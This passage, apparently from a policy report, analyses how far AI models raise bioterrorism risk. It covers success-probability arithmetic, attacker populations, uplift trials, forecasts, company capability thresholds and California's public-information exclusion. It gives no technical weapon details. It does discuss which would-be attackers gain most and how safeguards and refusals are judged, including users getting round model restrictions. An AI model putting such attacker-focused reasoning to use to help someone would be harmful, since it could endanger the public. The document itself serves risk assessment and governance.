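Olvera is right that the odds stay low, since more than nine in ten attempts fail even in the last row. But expected deaths rise in proportion to the chance of success, so the last row also means about ten times as many deaths. Modest help with every step does far more than nearly solving one of them. (Going from 50% to 70% is a ratio of 1.4, which happens to be the Active Site trial's uncertain pooled estimate for a typical task.)

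A step that AI can't help with limits the overall chance of success. If only 2% of people can get past one of the seven steps, that chance can't exceed 2%, however good AI becomes at the other six. Olvera suggests several candidates for such a step: living material spoils, laboratory equipment drifts and breaks, and someone working in secret can't call a technician. AI could still raise the overall chance, though. If the other six steps each have a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.03%, and an AI that made all six certain would multiply it by 64, to 2%.

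### Able people and second attempts

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step assumes that someone who has completed six steps is no more likely than anyone else to complete the seventh. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) gives the counterexample of a surgeon whose ten successful operations are a reason to expect better than average odds in the eleventh.

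Suppose half of the people who try are skilled enough to succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 50%, but 24% of people complete all seven steps, compared with 0.8% if everyone had a 50% chance at each step.

The effect of AI then depends on whom it helps. If it raised the weaker half from 10% to 50% at every step, the average at each step would rise to 70%, as in the last row of the table, but the share of people who complete all seven steps would rise only from 23.9% to 24.3%. We therefore can't tell from average success rates on separate tasks whether AI has increased the risk tenfold or barely at all.

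People can also retry a step that fails. With three attempts at each step, a 50% chance per attempt gives a 39% chance of completing all seven, and a 70% chance per attempt gives 83%. AI would only about double the success rate, but the gain would be 43 percentage points, compared with 7 when each step allows one attempt. Some steps don't allow a second attempt, because the first may have alerted the police. People also have to notice a failure before they can retry, and Olvera points out that those who skip checks may discover a mistake only three steps later.

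Most would-be attackers would probably not keep trying for long. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey of forecasters that, of the people who put a month into such a project, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The median forecaster in the survey put a science graduate's chance of making a virus at 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few who persist. To add many more successes, AI would have to speed up novices within the first three to six months, before the others give up. This makes the eight-week length of the Active Site trial more realistic than it might seem.

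### Why so few people try

Biosecurity practitioners told Olvera that biological attacks are rare partly because biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, and can't easily hide a vaccination programme to protect their own side. For almost any purpose, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. AI also makes the alternatives easier, so she doubts that it has yet changed which weapon an attacker would choose.

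Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed also said that the wish to start an epidemic is exceptionally rare. Terrorists often want publicity more than a high death toll, and an infectious disease might kill their own supporters.

But the argument about better alternatives doesn't apply to the few people who want to kill as many others as possible. A bomb can kill hundreds of people, but Righetti thinks only a weapon of mass destruction could plausibly kill hundreds of thousands. Some people may also be uninterested in biological weapons because the weapons are so hard to make. If AI made success look more likely, more of these people might try, so AI could raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success.

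Public records may also miss many attempts. Righetti found about eight public cases involving one particular poison in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

The risk can matter even if very few people want to carry out an attack, provided the harm would be large enough. If an attack that killed 2.5 million people happened once every 1,000 years, it would cause an average of 2,500 deaths a year. That would justify some precautions, but many ordinary diseases kill far more people, and Righetti himself ranks the present risk well below other public health priorities.

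### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti combined these pieces in a model for GovAI, a research organisation. The model covers attacks in which one to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He then asked what would happen if a trial found that AI enabled another 10 in 100 science graduates to make a known virus, and if AI-assisted attack plans reached the satisfactory range on RAND's scale.

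The table gives his central estimates for people who could afford the equipment. The last column combines these with his estimates of how many people would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory.

| Group | Number of people | Could make a known virus, now and with AI | Would try each year, per million, now and with AI | Approximate share of attack risk, now and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
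| Biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 75%, 20% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 20%, 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 5%, 20% |

In this scenario the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (These figures for deaths are medians from simulations. The means would probably be several times higher, because a few of the simulated outcomes are very large.)

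A trial could measure only one of the changes in the table, the graduates' rise from 1% to 11%. That rise alone would roughly triple the risk, but Active Site's trial found nothing close to it. The rest of the sevenfold increase comes from Righetti's judgement that AI would also help the other two groups and that more people without PhDs would try.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, including Kathleen Vogel, the critic of threat assessments. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. But they had read his draft first, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Some of their ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. Righetti's own 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to nearly 13% a year, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its final figure.

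### Many novices or a few trained people

People who worry most about novices point out that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, that would be about 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. Novices could then pose a greater risk than experts even if each novice was far less likely to succeed.

Righetti's estimates for the present support the opposite view. He thinks a biologist with a PhD is 200 times as likely as someone without a science degree to be able to make a virus, and 30 times as likely to try. The second figure is largely guesswork, but he reasons that biologists are more aware of the possibility and have a better chance of success. The man suspected of sending the 2001 letters was a researcher who had worked on the same agent. In the AI scenario, though, people without PhDs account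 for most of the risk, so each side could be right at a different time.

Some critics of the Active Site trial argued that it had studied the wrong people. Those with a little training know what to ask, can recognise some bad answers and may be stuck on a single problem. AI is therefore likely to help them before it helps novices, so a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would learn of the risk late. Matt Sharkey estimated that only a third of technically capable academics would work out the approach on their own, which supports this argument.

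This argument is less convincing for leading experts, who may need no help at all. Righetti focused on less capable attackers because AI adds little to what someone can already do. People between these groups may gain the most, such as a recent biology graduate who has worked in a laboratory but never on viruses.

It is hard to establish a baseline for experts because their skills vary more than those of novices, who all start near zero. A researcher three years out of a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology are both "experts", but a task that is routine for one may be new to the other. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison if the trial is large enough, but the more participants differ, the more of them it needs, and experts are expensive to recruit. Alternatively, each expert could do one task with AI and a similar one without it, with half of them using AI first.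 Researchers would then need two equally hard tasks, and would have to make sure that doing the first didn't teach people how to do the second.

A few companies have tested whether AI helps trained people with written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, half of the participants had doctorates in biology and half were students. Accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among those with doctorates and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of 33 participants with similar training, in which those with AI scored 64% and those without it scored 37%. That difference was statistically significant, though even the best plans were not fully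 workable.

These results suggest that AI can help trained people at least with written tasks, but nobody appears to have published a trial of whether it helps them in the laboratory. This is a serious gap because trained people account for most of the present risk in Righetti's model.

### What forecasters expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the increase was similar for some of the other AI abilities in the survey.

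Most participants thought AI would not match the team until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025.

Taken literally, this means that the experts' estimate should have risen to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later asked a different panel a very similar question, the median was again 0.3%. This may be because the first panel expected any AI that did so well on the test to be dangerous in other ways too. An AI that passed years earlier than expected would also have been a sign of faster progress in general. The 1.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how much risk the tested ability adds by itself.

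The second panel also considered a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. That result would raise the panel's median forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because many possible causes of an epidemic, such as accidents in professional laboratories, do not involve novices.

Nobody can check such forecasts in a reasonable time. A yearly risk of 0.3% means a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, while 1.5% means a 14% chance, so a decade without one would be likely in either case. Forecasters also disagree widely, with the middle half of Parry and colleagues' panel giving answers from 0.005% to 1%. On related questions, the first panel underestimated AI's performance on the virology test, and the second overestimated AI's help in the laboratory. The estimates are still a useful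 summary of informed opinion, and the median expert thinks the risk is small but not negligible.

The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected safeguards to reduce the risk. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were both in place. First, AI companies would have to keep the weights of their leading models private and prevent users from getting round the models' restrictions. Second, major economies would have to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

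The experts expected these measures, taken together, to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That figure is a forecast rather than a test result. Keeping model weights private may also be difficult already, because capable open models exist. Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on where the customer learned what to buy, so people who believe that everything is already on Google have as much reason to support it as people who worry about chatbots.

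## How company thresholds and laws treat publicly available information

AI companies have to decide how to release a model long before anyone can check a forecast about epidemics in 2028, so several publish capability thresholds in advance. To write a threshold, a company has to choose whom the model would be helping, how much help counts, and what to compare that help with. Legislators make similar choices when they define the risks a law covers.

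### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. This assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI says it will halt development of a model at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

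The High threshold's baseline is 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so it compares a model with a world that had search engines but no popular chatbots. In the invented example, 8 in 100 novices succeed with ordinary search, 14 with last year's model and 15 with the new one. The increase that matters to OpenAI is the 7 over search, not the 1 over last year's model. The availability argument still works under this baseline, but only if a novice could have done as well with the tools of 2021. Being able to find the answer on Google today is not enough, especially if an AI wrote it.

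It is less clear whether the baseline includes information published since 2021, such as a 2024 paper that anyone can now read without using AI. If OpenAI freezes only the tools at 2021, the baseline includes the paper. If it freezes the whole internet, the paper's contents count as something a model adds to the baseline when it passes them on.

The framework also doesn't quantify "meaningful", and it defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That could include a biology graduate with months of laboratory experience, who would have been too experienced for Active Site's trial. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds the meaning of the High threshold unclear. The wording may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

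OpenAI tracks a type of harm under its Preparedness Framework only if it is "net new", among other conditions. This means that existing tools don't already make the harm possible at the same scale, for the same kind of attacker and at the same cost. Even if a state laboratory could already make a weapon from published papers, the harm could still be net new if AI enabled a novice with little money to make it.

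Present-day alternatives can still affect OpenAI's safeguards. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they are. According to Fortune (2025), AI safety experts disagreed about the policy changes, though several praised OpenAI for publishing the new framework.

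The clause follows from the argument that a developer can control only what its own release adds. But the requirement to stay more protective than a careless rival is easy to meet. If the rival's safeguards stop half of misuse attempts and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped 60% and still meet this requirement. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

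### Search engines as a risk tier

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explicitly uses search engines as a baseline. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The lowest of its three tiers covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". The second tier repeats the High threshold, including the 2021 baseline. One of that tier's examples is accurate, detailed help that a non-specialist would find hard to get from the open internet or manuals.

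"Difficult to obtain" is a better test than "not online" because it takes the searcher into account. But the examples for the lowest tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures. Supporters of the assistant view expect these to be among the things that help novices most. OpenAI may have put them in that tier because published protocols contain similar instructions, but it gives no reason in the document.

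The lowest tier also includes AI models that provide minor uplift or lower barriers for experts. Yet in Righetti's risk model, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the current risk. An AI model that helped many of them make a known virus but gave novices little help might stay in the lowest tier.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's 2025 threshold concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining a weapon and using it. OpenAI's threshold covers a similar group. When Anthropic introduced its safety levels in 2023, it gave search engines and textbooks as examples of the baseline, so the comparison that sceptics ask for was part of its policy from the start.

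In its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic separates CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, for novel ones. The argument that the information is already public is weaker for CB-2, as it is for AI tools that design proteins. Uplift alone also doesn't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, because even the best plans in Anthropic's 2026 trial with trained biologists were not fully workable.

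Google DeepMind's 2025 framework concerns uplift that enables people with low to medium resources to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A threshold based on expected harm is closer to what matters than one based only on the success rate, but it is harder to test.

Meta's 2025 framework reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, while a lower level covers significant uplift short of that. Taken literally, "uniquely" supports the availability argument, because a model would not meet that standard if a website, a tutor or another company's model would also enable the attack. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability would cross the threshold, but later ones might not. In the invented example, 14 in 100 novices already succeed with last year's model, so a new model with which 15 succeed would hardly be unique, though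 its success rate would still be well above OpenAI's baseline.

### How companies have applied the thresholds

Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach its High threshold in biology. The following month it treated ChatGPT agent as High. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the product, which can browse the web and use other software for its user, would help a novice enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic had made a similar decision in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It kept its ordinary safeguards for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.

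These decisions involve a lot of judgement. In a more recent case, on 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to organisations it approves. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer requests. OpenAI classified it as High in biology, one level below Critical.

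Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of biological risk knowledge developed with Gryphon Scientific, and Astra refused 29.2%. Rosalind got 78.3% right, just under the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, since safety training may be hiding knowledge that the model has, and that score was 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the High threshold on three of four evaluations.

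Counting refusals as correct answers is cautious, and reasonable if an attacker might find a way around them. But the High threshold is about how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and the test measures only what the model knows, with no internet-only group for comparison. Someone still has to judge whether a score of 85% means that a novice would do better with the model than with a search engine.

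On the same day, OpenAI corrected one of Astra's scores on a SecureBio biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original figure came from a run with web search switched on, while the models in the comparison were tested without it. If the lower figure comes from a run without search, web search added only about two points to the model's score.

### Showing uplift and failing to rule it out

Having evidence that a model gives dangerous help is very different from lacking evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a company decides that a 10-percentage-point gain in novices' success rate would be serious. The table gives four possible trial results.

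| 95% confidence interval for AI's effect, in percentage points | Shows some uplift | Rules out a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| +2 to +8 | Yes | Yes |
| +3 to +20 | Yes | No |
| −3 to +5 | No | Yes |
| −4 to +14 | No | No |

Active Site's main result is of the kind shown in the last row. A sceptic could correctly cite such a result as a failure to find uplift, and a cautious company as a reason for safeguards.

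In practice, companies rely mostly on test scores. Like Epoch AI, OpenAI accepts in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it. As models approach perfect scores on these tests, companies can no longer use them to rule out danger, but the high scores provide little evidence of danger either. A finding of "cannot rule out" may therefore partly reflect tests that have become too easy.

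Further testing sometimes settles whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. Software tests can run in days, but a laboratory trial of the same question in biology would take months.

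That delay is the main reason to add safeguards before anyone has shown uplift. If the company waits for proof, it could discover a real danger only after an attack. It can loosen the safeguards later if the danger turns out not to be real.

The main objection is that almost any capable model would fail such a test. No affordable trial can exclude a small increase in risk, so a company that acts whenever it cannot rule out harm may never find a reason to stop. Legitimate researchers would go on having questions refused. Outsiders might also mistake a precaution for a finding and cite the "High" label as proof that a model can help make weapons. (A company may not mind that reputation, since it makes the model sound powerful.)

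The objection is more convincing against safeguards that are broad or hard to reverse. Blocking a narrow set of answers for the general public while giving approved laboratories fuller access, as OpenAI does with Rosalind, leaves most scientific uses unaffected, though it disadvantages independent researchers and small institutions that can't get approval. Companies could answer much of the rest of the objection by stating beforehand which result would lead them to relax the safeguards, so that sceptics could win the argument with evidence.

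### California's exclusion for public information

California has put a form of the availability argument into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One way a model could cause such harm is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

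The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information a model outputs if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). This exclusion narrows what companies have to assess and disclose, without making any answer legal or illegal. It may also narrow what they must report after an attack, because the incidents they have to report include harm from a catastrophic risk.

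Legislators added the exclusion late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among amendments meant to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The letters quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the final debate, discuss matters such as company size, trade secrets and penalties, so they are little help in deciding what "substantially similar form" means.

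The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a different test. It would have excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the models it covered. The two tests address different premises of the availability argument. Under the vetoed bill, it mattered whether an ordinary person could find the information, so a fact in an obscure thesis might not have counted as public. The enacted law has no ordinary-person standard, but it requires the public version to resemble what the model produces. Neither test depends on whether a reader could tell the correct version from the wrong ones.

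The vetoed bill and the enacted law also treat other AI models differently. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so an answer from a smaller chatbot might have counted as a public source. The law's exclusion requires a source other than any foundation model, so developers cannot cite one another's chatbots, much as the internet-only group in a trial cannot use AI. If someone wrote a web page with a chatbot, it is unclear whether the page or the model counts as the source of its information.

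The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes the risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at any stage from design to use. This description, which OpenAI also uses in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no exception for public information. A developer could still cite a website as evidence that the barrier was already low, but that evidence would not be conclusive. New York's governor presented the RAISE Act, which she signed in December 2025, as building on California's framework, so California's experience with its exclusion for public information could matter in New York too.

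### Ten public facts in one answer

Suppose ten facts are each on a different public website, and no website contains anything like the whole answer. A user describes a project and some equipment to a model, which selects the ten facts, puts them in order and explains how they apply. Does California's exclusion cover the model's answer?

On one reading, the exclusion covers the model's list, because it applies to information and all ten pieces of information are public. The model has rearranged them, but "substantially similar" doesn't mean identical, and a good librarian could have compiled the same list. This reading is also easier for developers to apply, because checking whether a fact is online is simpler than judging whether an arrangement of facts is new.

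On the other reading, the exception doesn't apply, because the answer as a whole has no public equivalent. If each fact only had to be public, the words "in a substantially similar form" would add very little. The law also refers to "a source" rather than several sources that someone would have to combine, though this is weak evidence by itself because California's codes generally let the singular include the plural. A better argument is that the law concerns expert-level assistance, and much of an expert's help is knowing which public facts matter and how they fit together.

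The choice between these readings could greatly change the risk that a developer has to assess. Suppose an answer combines ten facts, and a novice has an 80% chance of finding and recognising each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On the first reading, the whole answer is public because each part is fairly easy to find. On the second, the developer has to consider the roughly 89% of novices who would not have assembled it. The true share who find all ten would be higher than 11%, because the chances aren't really independent.

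The second reading seems to fit the words better, though a court could reasonably choose the first. If a single review article already listed the ten facts in order, both readings would exclude most of the answer. But if the model worked out why the user's own experiment had failed, that part of its answer would be new information, which neither reading would clearly exclude.

For now, developers will mostly decide for themselves which interpretation to use when they write their assessments. OpenAI's lowest tier includes models that gather public information "within distinct domains", which suggests that ten facts from one field would cause little concern. But its second tier includes help that a non-specialist would struggle to find, whether or not each part is public. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises to assess such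 answers could break the law by not doing so, even if the exclusion covers the answers.
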